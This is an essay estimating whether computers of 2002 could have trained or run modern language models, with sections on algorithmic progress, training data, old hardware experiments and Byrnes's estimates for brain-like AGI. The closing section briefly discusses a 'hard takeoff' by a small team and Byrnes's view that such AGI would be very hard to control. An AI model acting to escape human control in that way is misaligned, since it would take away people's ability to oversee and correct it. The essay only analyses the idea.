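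The sixteen desktops had a combined peak of 128 billion FLOP/s on short numbers, so this would have taken them 49 days at peak speed, or about six and a half months at a quarter of it. At half a million tokens per step, exchanging updates over the network would have added only a day or two. Each computer would have needed 2 or 3 gigabytes of memory rather than half a gigabyte, but Eder's $710 machine had 1.5. Gundlach found that the computation needed in this contest has fallen nearly in proportion to the time, so the 1.43-minute recipe would probably have taken the cluster about half as long as the 3-minute one, or between three weeks and three months.

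A model of this size writes grammatical sentences, but its text soon loses coherence. It still compresses text to about one bit per letter, half as many as the best compression programs of 2003 needed. A few people with $16,000 could have trained it in 2002 if they had known how.

Discovering a training recipe takes more computing than carrying it out, because researchers have to try many ideas that fail. Karpathy tests changes to nanochat on a small model that trains in about five minutes on eight H100s. If the chips run at 40% of their peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s, each test takes about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The Earth Simulator could have run three such tests a day, and the sixteen desktops about four a year. According to programmerraja, an AI agent found the improvements behind the record of 9 March in roughly two days. If it ran five-minute tests one after another, it could have run at most 576,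 which would have taken the Earth Simulator about six months. The Earth Simulator was therefore fast enough for serious research on small language models. The sixteen desktops could have carried out a finished recipe but were far too slow to discover one.

### Other calculations of this kind

dynomight asked why nobody trained GPT-2 on BlueGene/L, a $290 million IBM machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. By November 2005 it could do 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, enough to do 10²¹ FLOP in 41 days. The calculation assumes that the machine runs at full speed throughout, and at a quarter of peak it would take five and a half months.

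The obvious answer is that the necessary methods did not exist and the laboratory was interested in nuclear weapons, but dynomight thought this only raised the question of why nobody had invented the methods. In a thought experiment, civilisation collapses and recovers the technology of 2005, remembering only that 10²¹ FLOP and a lot of text will produce a useful text generator. dynomight expected those people to build one sooner than we did, because they would know that the effort was worthwhile. In 2000 researchers did not know what a good language model would cost or how good it could be, so they had no reason to buy a supercomputer for one. On this view, they lacked both the method and the knowledge that it was worth pursuing.

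Epoch AI calculated that the largest training run anyone could have carried out in 2012 on the GTX 580, the graphics card used in that year's breakthrough in image recognition, was 10²⁶ FLOP over three months. It would have required 16 million cards costing about $5 billion. The cards alone would have drawn about 4 gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce. Epoch AI's simulator models how fast the cards compute and exchange data. It assumes 1.58 trillion FLOP/s and 3 gigabytes of memory per card, with eight cards in each computer and 1 gigabyte per second between computers. Epoch AI marks its figures for network delays and for the usable share of the card's speed as speculative.

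At Eder's prices of March 2002, enough processors to do 10²⁶ FLOP in three months would have cost $5 trillion, a thousand times as much and nearly half of that year's US GDP. Yudkowsky had hoped to use the Internet instead. Half a billion computers running at a billion FLOP/s each would have needed more than six years for the same computation, even if exchanging data had taken no time.

MIT FutureTech spreads the price of a machine over its working life and adds the cost of electricity. ENIAC, the US Army's 1946 computer, did about 500 FLOP/s and ran for nine years. The table applies the same method to the Earth Simulator, using a seven-year life and a quarter of its peak speed, but leaves out electricity.

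| Machine | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | $9 billion trillion |
| Earth Simulator, 2002 | about $40 trillion |
| Titan, 2012 | $12 billion |
| Rented H100 chips, 2026 | $105 million |

A government could have paid for such a run in 2012. In 2002 the run would have needed about 44,000 Earth Simulators, so no government could have done it. These figures assume that the program and the text to train it on were already available.

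### Was there enough text?

A reader of dynomight's blog doubted that anyone could have collected GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text in 2005, and nobody replied. OpenAI had gathered the text from about 8 million web pages that users of Reddit, a discussion site founded in 2005, had linked to and voted for.

There was plenty of text in 2002, however. Google advertised about 2 billion web pages on its search page, and its archive of Usenet, an older system of discussion groups, held some 700 million messages. If each web page had 2 kilobytes of readable text, which is a guess, the pages alone contained about 4,000 gigabytes. The recipe of March 2026 uses about 6.4 billion tokens, or roughly 30 gigabytes, which would have fitted on one ordinary hard disk. Collecting that much would have required finding one suitable page in every 130 or so. The small model of the other contest needs only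 about 3 gigabytes.

Larger models would have run short of training text. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, about a third of all the text on Google's pages, regardless of quality. By a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 18 trillion tokens, or some 80,000 gigabytes, which is twenty times what those pages held. MIT FutureTech argues that collections of this size were not possible until hardware improved, because they needed hundreds of millions of people with cheap computers to write the text, and good character-recognition software to scan printed books.

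Data quality is a more serious problem for the small runs, because nobody in 2002 had a large language model to select the training text. nanochat's first records used FineWeb-Edu, whose makers had such a model rate web pages for their educational value. In March 2026 Karpathy switched to another carefully chosen collection, and the record fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

It is uncertain how much longer training would have taken with the text available in 2002. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses that better text accounts for a factor of 8 in the 600-fold fall in the price of GPT-2-level training since 2019. Gundlach thinks the text itself accounts for only a factor of 2 to 4, and that much of the remaining saving came from using it better, since OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on the same pages about ten times. If the text of 2002 was between 2 and 8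 times less useful, the Earth Simulator would have taken three to eleven weeks instead of ten days, which is still practical.

### Running a model of 2026

Deering's claim was about running a finished program on a desktop, for which the size of the model matters most. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* ranks K2 Horizon 3.7B first among freely available models with up to 4 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 1.9 gigabytes. A stronger candidate is 1-bit Bonsai 27B, which the company PrismML made by compressing a model with 27 billion parameters to 3.9 gigabytes, a little more than one bit per parameter.

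To produce one token, the processor has to read the whole model from memory and do 2 FLOP per parameter. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two determines the time per token.

| Model | Size | Reading it at 2.1 GB/s | Arithmetic at 8 billion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B, at 4 bits | 0.85 GB | 0.4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| K2 Horizon 3.7B, at 4 bits | 1.9 GB | 0.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
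| 1-bit Bonsai 27B | 3.9 GB | 1.9 seconds | 6.8 seconds |

None of these models fits into the half gigabyte of memory in a typical desktop of 2002. With 2 or 3 gigabytes installed, the desktop could have run K2 Horizon at about one token a second, a third as fast as people talk. Without the extra memory, the desktop would have had to read most of the model from a hard disk for every token, which would have taken more than half a minute each time. Bonsai is too big even for an upgraded machine, since most desktops of 2002 could use no more than 4 gigabytes and the model also needs working space.

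With some added memory, the sixteen-desktop cluster could have held Bonsai, with a few of the model's layers on each computer. A token would still have taken 6.8 seconds, because it would have had to pass through the computers in turn, but the cluster could have worked on sixteen questions at once.

In the company's own tests, reported in PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), the squeezed model averaged 91.7% in mathematics, 81.9% in programming, 73.4% in knowledge and reasoning, and 66.0% in using software tools. The mathematics tests included the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which gives strong school students three hours for 15 problems. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If it wrote 10,000 tokens per problem, the cluster would have finished the examination in 19 hours.

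By Moravec's estimate, a cluster of this size was more than a thousand times too slow to match a brain, but on this examination it would have been only about six times slower than a student. A language model can therefore do some hard intellectual work with far less computing than the brain-based estimates suggest, as Deering and McCarthy believed. But examination mathematics is among the things language models do best. Bonsai's lower score for using tools is a better guide to how it would manage a long practical task, and it could not be trusted to design Deering's molecular machines.

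The Earth Simulator could have run much larger models. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would have taken up a fifth of its memory and needed 2 trillion FLOP per token. If delays between the nodes were small, the machine could have generated 18 tokens a second, which is several times as fast as people talk.

Nobody could have made these models in 2002. If the 27-billion-parameter model behind Bonsai was trained on 30 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a recent model, its training took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or more than 4,000 years on the Earth Simulator. Much of the ability of small models also comes from training on text written by larger ones, which Byrnes considers the main reason small models have improved so fast. Leitl's bootstrap problem is very large here, because a program that could have run on a cluster that cost as much as a car would have been hard to produce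 even with all the computers in the world.

### Old computers that have run language models

Some people have tried this on real machines. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes how the company bought a Pentium II computer with 128 megabytes of memory for £118.88 and adapted 700 lines of C code by Karpathy to run on it. The engineers had to transfer files with an old protocol and use a 26-year-old compiler.

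| Model | Tokens per second on the Pentium II |
|---|---|
| 260,000 parameters | 39 |
| 15 million parameters | 1.03 |
| 1 billion parameters (estimated) | 0.0093 |

The company estimated that the largest model would take nearly two minutes per token. It timed a part that fitted into memory and added the time for reading the rest from disk, rather than running the model in full. The two smaller models write very simple children's stories. The one with 260,000 parameters is about a hundred thousand times smaller than Bonsai, so its speed is almost no evidence about whether the computer could run a generally intelligent program.

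The measurements are more useful as a check on the calculations for 2002. At 1.03 tokens a second, the 15-million-parameter model runs at about 31 million FLOP/s, roughly a tenth of a Pentium II's peak. If a program in 2002 had also run at a tenth of peak speed, K2 Horizon would have taken nine seconds per token, and the cluster would have needed eight days for the mathematics examination. Careful programming could recover much of the lost speed.

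The programmer Chris Wellons ran a model with 360 million parameters on a Windows XP laptop from about 2008. Willison (2024) quotes his remark that such technology would have been worth billions of dollars when the laptop was new, but does not report how fast the model ran.

rahen, an anonymous commenter on the forum Hacker News, took the Pentium II as proof that "we were held back by ideas" rather than hardware. Another commenter, alganet, replied that somebody has to train a model before anyone can run it, and estimated that training even this tiny one would have taken 100 gigabytes of memory for a year. That estimate scales down from Meta's training of a model of 8 billion parameters, which alganet equated with 150 machines running for a year, and it is far too high. A model of 300,000 parameters needs about 5 megabytes of memory for training. With a billion tokens, the training takes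 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or ten days on a 2002 desktop at a quarter of its peak.

So rahen was right that the hardware for this model existed, but alganet's objection about training data is stronger. The story-writing models learned from millions of short stories in simple words, which OpenAI's much larger models had written for that purpose. alganet quoted a paper on LeNet-5, a program that read handwritten digits. According to the paper, such a network would have needed several weeks of training in 1989 and more data than its developers had.

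### How far could the requirement fall?

All these figures are upper limits, because a better program might run on a machine of 2002 even where a program of 2026 is too big or too slow.

The Earth Simulator would have needed about a year to train a model like GPT-2 with the methods of 2019, but only ten days with those of 2026. Better methods could similarly reduce the 88,000 years it would need to train a recent large model.

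Children also learn from far fewer words. They hear perhaps 100 million by their early teens, while nanochat's model needs over 6 billion tokens to reach the level of a kindergartener. A method of learning from so few words must exist, since the brain uses one, but it may not need less computing. Cotra estimates that a brain does 10²⁴ FLOP while growing up, more than it took to train GPT-3.

Byrnes expects a later kind of AI to replace language models and to get from nothing to AGI with very little computing. He argues that researchers soon get close to the best a given method can do, and that large savings come from changing the method. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer, the design that nearly all language models use, improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 have cut the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. If he is right, the times for training large models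 on the Earth Simulator have little bearing on what a better method could have done there. But he says he has never trained a language model and wrote the analysis quickly, and nobody has yet built the kind of AI he expects.

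## Has progress since 2002 come from more computing or from better ideas?

OpenAI trained GPT-2 around the start of 2019 with about 10²¹ FLOP, and by March 2026 programmers could match it with 3 × 10¹⁹. This saving is measured in operations rather than hours or dollars, so it doesn't reflect faster chips. Researchers call it algorithmic progress and usually state it as a halving time, the time it takes for the computing needed for a fixed result to fall by half.

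In this case the computing needed fell by a factor of 33 in about 85 months. That is about five halvings, or one every 17 months. If GPT-2 took 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, the factor is 90, which is about six and a half halvings, or one every 13 months. Part of the saving also came from cleaner training text, which few people would count as a better idea.

Companies can't measure their largest models this way, because nobody wants to pay to train last year's design at this year's size. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026), who had revised Cotra's forecasting model, guesses at the method they use instead. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The company looks at how its 2025 methods improved with size and calculates that they would have needed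 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. It concludes that the new methods are 3.3 times as efficient. If it had compared both sets of methods at the 2025 size, it might have found a gain of only 2.5 times. The answers differ because some methods help more in larger training runs.

### A rate for the whole field

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate for language models. It uses published results for hundreds of models to separate statistically the effect of a model's date from the effects of its size and amount of training text. Its central estimate is a halving time of 8.4 months, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 months to 14.3.

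That interval is wider than it looks because the halvings compound. Over ten years, a halving time of 8.4 months reduces the computing needed for training by a factor of about 20,000. The factor is only about 340 at 14.3 months, and 100 million at 4.5 months.

The central estimate of the gain from better ideas between 2012 and 2023 was 22,000 times, while the computing that developers used grew about 10 million times. Because the two gains multiply, the fairest way to compare them is to count factors of ten. Computing contributed about seven and ideas a little over four, or roughly 60% and 40% of the total.

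### Which ideas made the difference?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which ideas had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They ran ablation experiments on a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replacing one modern part at a time with an older one and measuring how much more computing the model then needed to predict text equally well.

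| Modern part | What it does | Computing saved |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation | Shapes each artificial neuron's response | 1.17 times |
| Rotary position encoding | Marks the order of the words | 1.44 times |
| Normalisation before each layer | Keeps numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87 times |
| AdamW optimiser | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67 times |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of the adjustments during training | less than 1.05 times |

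Gundlach and colleagues also compared the complete modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading earlier design. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from switching from LSTM to Transformer, predicts a total saving of 21.7 times, but the measured total was 7.9 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. Someone who tested each part this way would overestimate its contribution.

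Some improvements were hard to test on small models, so the estimates for them come from other research. Using only part of the network for each token reduces the computing needed by a factor of about 2, better training text by about 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens by about 1.6. Combined with the measured factor of 7.9, these give a factor of 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

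They found most of the missing factor by training models of different sizes. A model's loss is its average error in predicting text. Some of this error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and they set that part at 1.9. The rest followed a simple curve:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is the computing used in training, A is a constant and α determines how quickly extra computing helps. They measured an α of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the computing therefore removes about 19% of the Transformer's avoidable error but only 14% of the LSTM's. The Transformer's lead grows with every further factor of ten. To match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing. To match one trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 29 times as much.

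The other large gain came from a better rule for dividing a computing budget between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, advised developers to use most of any increase in computing for a bigger model. Under their rule, developers with ten times the computing would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla and showed that developers should increase both equally, which means multiplying each by about 3.2 for the same increase in computing. Kaplan's team got the rule wrong partly because its experiments were small. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the correction rather than measuring it.

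Their reconstruction for a typical large budget of 2023, which was 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, looks like this:

| Change | Computing saved | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, so that savings that multiply together can be expressed as percentages that add up to 100%. Two changes account for 88% of the total. Hanson and Lenat had expected progress to come mostly from many small insights, but in this reconstruction the small ones contributed little.

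However, the reconstruction assumes that curves from experiments of at most around 10¹⁷ FLOP hold for budgets about 100,000 times larger. When the team varied the gap between the two values of α by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The same two changes still accounted for most of the gain. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than its curve predicts. Nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's rule, either.

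Even 3,360 times is less than a sixth of the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated. Better training text, which the reconstruction leaves out, could explain some of the difference. Their estimate may also be too high. The economist Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that it could be about ten times too large, because the models that used the most computing also tended to use the most efficient methods.

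The result also means that a yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older model is used for comparison. If developers stopped inventing anything and trained the same modern Transformer with more computing each year, its efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's lead grows with size. It wouldn't grow at all compared with a slightly older Transformer. Some of the progress that earlier studies credited to ideas therefore came from applying more computing to an idea that people already had.

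### The same ideas on a small machine

A desktop of 2002 could do about 10¹⁵ FLOP in a week at a quarter of its peak speed. With that much computing, all the ideas that Gundlach and colleagues tested reduced the computing needed by a combined factor of 7.9. Ordinary improvements in chips provided the same gain in five or six years. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that with 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of better algorithms may have given only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they assume from better hardware over the same period.

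So the most valuable ideas of the period would have been of little use to someone working at home in 2002. They might not even have looked promising, since a method that is much better than the alternative with a lot of computing power can be slightly worse with only a little. People on the lists usually imagined that the missing insight would let a small computer do the work of a large one, but the Transformer mostly made large computers more useful.

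Better text helped small models more than better designs did. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han combined model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from different years. They trained each combination with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested it on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Newer text cut the computing needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 44 in six years, so the computing needed halved every 13 months. This agrees well with the GPT-2 figures.

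Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on design was unimportant. Large training runs used to fail for many reasons, such as adjustments to the parameters growing out of control or chips running out of memory. Much of the research removed these obstacles, which let developers use far more computing but didn't necessarily reduce the amount needed for a given result. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection of training text matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well, but their own models were too small to test this.

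### How much computing does it take to find a better method?

Leitl's bootstrap objection was that finding an efficient program might take far more computing than running it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested something close to this. He listed 36 innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing was used to develop each one. About half would still have been possible with no more computing than was used to train GPT-2. The Earth Simulator could have done that much in one to three years. Among the innovations that needed substantial computing, the amount used had doubled every year.

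This is good news for someone who wants to invent things on a modest machine, but it covers only ideas that worked. METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026) points out that the history of the public contest to train a small GPT-2 quickly also contains only successes, so nobody can add up the resources used by the failures. METR also doubts that results from a model of 124 million parameters will always carry over to the largest models. Some results do carry over. For example, one early record came from a new optimiser called Muon, and the Chinese company Moonshot later used a version of it to train a model with a trillion parameters.

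The Transformer fits Leitl's argument less well. At a quarter of its peak speed, the Earth Simulator could have trained the 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP Transformer in under an hour and the LSTM that matched it, which needed 29 times as much computation, in about a day. A few laboratories therefore had enough computing power in 2002 to compare the two. Although LSTMs had existed since 1997, nobody had yet designed the Transformer. However, its inventors reached that design after years of work on neural machine translation, which became practical only on much faster computers.

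Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula for how people and experiments combine. If both matter equally, the rate at which researchers find better methods is proportional to

√(research labour × computing for experiments)

If computing stays fixed, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour. By the same formula, researchers with a ten-thousandth of today's computing would find new methods at a hundredth of today's rate. This supports a mild form of the bootstrap objection, in which slow machines delay discoveries but don't prevent them. But Cotra assumed the formula for convenience, and it can't describe a discovery that needs some minimum amount of computing, or one that needs no experiments.

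### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements that it would normally keep from competitors. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that most of the ability of modern AI comes from training a model to predict a very large collection of text well. Pachocki therefore proposed tracking progress by how well a model predicts text before any further training.

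The measure, log-perplexity, is the same as the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, here "chocolate", averaged over all the tokens in the test. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 40% would score 0.92.

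OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. The table lists the scores from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and adds the probability each score corresponds to.

| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The level at which groundbreaking mathematics began | 0.76 | 47% |
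| The level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but takes less than one at the new rate.

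Before the jump, loss had improved slowly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 predicted text hardly better than GPT-4 had almost three years before, although it was far more capable. OpenAI had made most of its progress in those years through reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, whose rule Chinchilla had corrected and who was by now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and pointed out that loss leaves out this second stage altogether. Loss therefore doesn't measure the gains from one of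 the most productive ideas of the period.

Don't Worry About the Vase also reports that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. The blog says this is unlikely, though OpenAI had admitted that its test sample was small.

### How much of the jump came from ideas?

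OpenAI plotted its losses against dates, and Raschka wished for the same plot against training FLOP. Without it, any estimate of the split between computing and ideas depends on the lowest loss that any model could reach on this code, which OpenAI hasn't published. If the loss follows the same kind of curve as the small Transformers, with an α of 0.093, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 7 times the computing when the lowest possible loss is zero and about 130 times when it is 0.5.

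The computing used to train notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, or about 17 over two years. If a company had put off a larger training run for two years, more computing could therefore account for the whole improvement in the first case. In the second case, the company would also need methods about eight times as efficient.

OpenAI seems to have delayed a scale-up of its pretraining. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous comment on METR's analysis, proposes that the company failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described that spring's model in similar terms. On this account, ideas deserve much of the credit, but people developed them gradually, and the jump was sudden only because OpenAI put them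 to use all at once.

Other evidence points to large gains from methods alone. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the small company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, one of the best open Chinese models, with about a fiftieth of the computing. The training run cost about $500,000 and used roughly half as many FLOP as GPT-3's. The reduction in computing was 48-fold on unseen program code, 45-fold on research papers, and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. Magic compared how well the models predict text, so the figures don't show how useful its model would be after further training.

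METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and were confident that faster growth in training computing didn't explain it. METR tentatively credited about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. But the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

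The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The pace of OpenAI's progress had already doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. AI agents were too weak then to have helped much. Anthropic's doubling came about a year later and looks much the same, so it might also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, Anthropic gained from one important idea and the computing power to use it, and METR credited too much to AI assistance.

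If METR is right, the contributions of computing and ideas become hard to separate. AI agents that propose and test new methods run on many chips, so a company can now use computing to generate some of its ideas, much as Leitl expected in 2002.

### Sutton's lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the history of AI shows that general methods that can use more computing eventually win by a large margin. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to build in what people know about the problem. This helped for a while and was satisfying, but progress then levelled off, and others overtook them with search or learning on a much larger scale. Sutton thought this happened because researchers planned for the computers they had, even though computing was getting exponentially cheaper and a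 slightly longer project would have far more of it.

Sutton's argument resembles Moravec's thesis that AI keeps pace with its hardware, but Sutton gives ideas a larger role because people still have to invent the general methods. The Transformer closely fits his description of such a method. McCarthy had complained that chess programs used brute force instead of understanding. Sutton agreed that they did, but thought the programmers had been right to take that approach.

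The rule is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Simulated evolution is as general as any method and can use unlimited computing, yet it has not produced anything like a language model. AIXItl is even more general but hopeless in practice. The rule therefore narrows the search for good ideas but doesn't identify them or specify how much computing is enough. It does count against the hope, common on the lists, that someone who understood intelligence well enough wouldn't need large machines.

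### Byrnes's missing algorithm

Steven Byrnes still thinks a version of that hope is likely to come true, but he fears it because he thinks it would make AGI very hard to control. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) estimates how much computing it would take to run an AGI that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, once people had spent a few years making it more efficient. He gives a 75% chance that a single gaming computer from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run it at human speed. He gives an 85% chance that a gaming computer from 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

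His argument starts from Carlsmith's survey of the brain:

1. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ signals cross the brain's synapses each second. (Carlsmith had allowed up to 10¹⁵.)
2. One FLOP per signal is enough, where Carlsmith allowed up to 100.
3. This gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, close to the graphics card's 8.3 × 10¹³.
4. A program that uses the brain's methods directly, without imitating neurons, should need much less, perhaps by another factor of 100.

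For the last step, he compares multiplying numbers directly on a laptop with having the laptop simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them. The simulation takes vastly longer. He admits that he doesn't justify the factor of 100. He also estimates that the brain has learned less than 100 billion bits of information that can't be compressed further, or about 12 gigabytes, compared with the 100,000 gigabytes Moravec had allowed.

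The extra factor of 100 lowers the range to between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP/s. The sixteen desktops of 2002 had a combined peak just above the bottom of that range, and with some added memory they could have held the 12 gigabytes. Byrnes's position is therefore the best modern defence of the claim that ordinary computers of 2002 were nearly enough to run AGI, although it implies that a single desktop was at least twelve times too slow.

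Other people's guesses vary widely. Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence could probably write a human-level program for a 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts this because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and he suspects that this is too little to hold what the program would need to know about a complicated world. At the other end, the median guess of 108 forecasters on the website Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which Byrnes considers at least 3,000 times too high.

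A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the essay accepts Byrnes's count of signals but not his comparison with a graphics card. The commenter points out that the brain's operations are sparse, meaning that only a few of its synapses are active at any moment, and that graphics cards run such networks very differently. A card reaches its top speed only when it can use each number from memory many times. An RTX 4090 reads about 10¹² bytes a second. If each of 10¹⁴ signals a second needed a new byte from memory, the card would be a hundred times too slow, whatever its speed in FLOP/s. Byrnes's factor of 100, which he didn't justify, would just cover the difference.

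The computing needed for training is harder to estimate. Byrnes notes that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times lower for brains than for language models, and he has no good explanation. If a brain-like program ran on 10¹² FLOP/s and learned for thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds), its training would take 10²¹ FLOP, the same as GPT-2's. The Earth Simulator could have done that in about a year, but it would have taken a century if the program needed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

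*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) returns to the old picture of a hard takeoff started by a small team with very little computing, a "brain in a box in a basement". The obvious objection is that the kind of algorithm Byrnes expects would be worth so much money that somebody would have found it already. Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare in profitable fields, though he names a few, such as wheels on suitcases.

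In the 2023 essay he had thought it quite plausible that a startup or a university group would find such an algorithm, because people do far more experiments on small machines than on large ones. The history of the Transformer counts against this to some extent. Its curve was steeper than the LSTM's, but people saw how much that mattered only after they had spent a great deal on computing. A brain-like algorithm might instead show its advantage on a single graphics card. Thousands of researchers have had such cards for more than ten years, which makes an easy discovery less likely, but they have worked mostly on improving familiar kinds of neural network.
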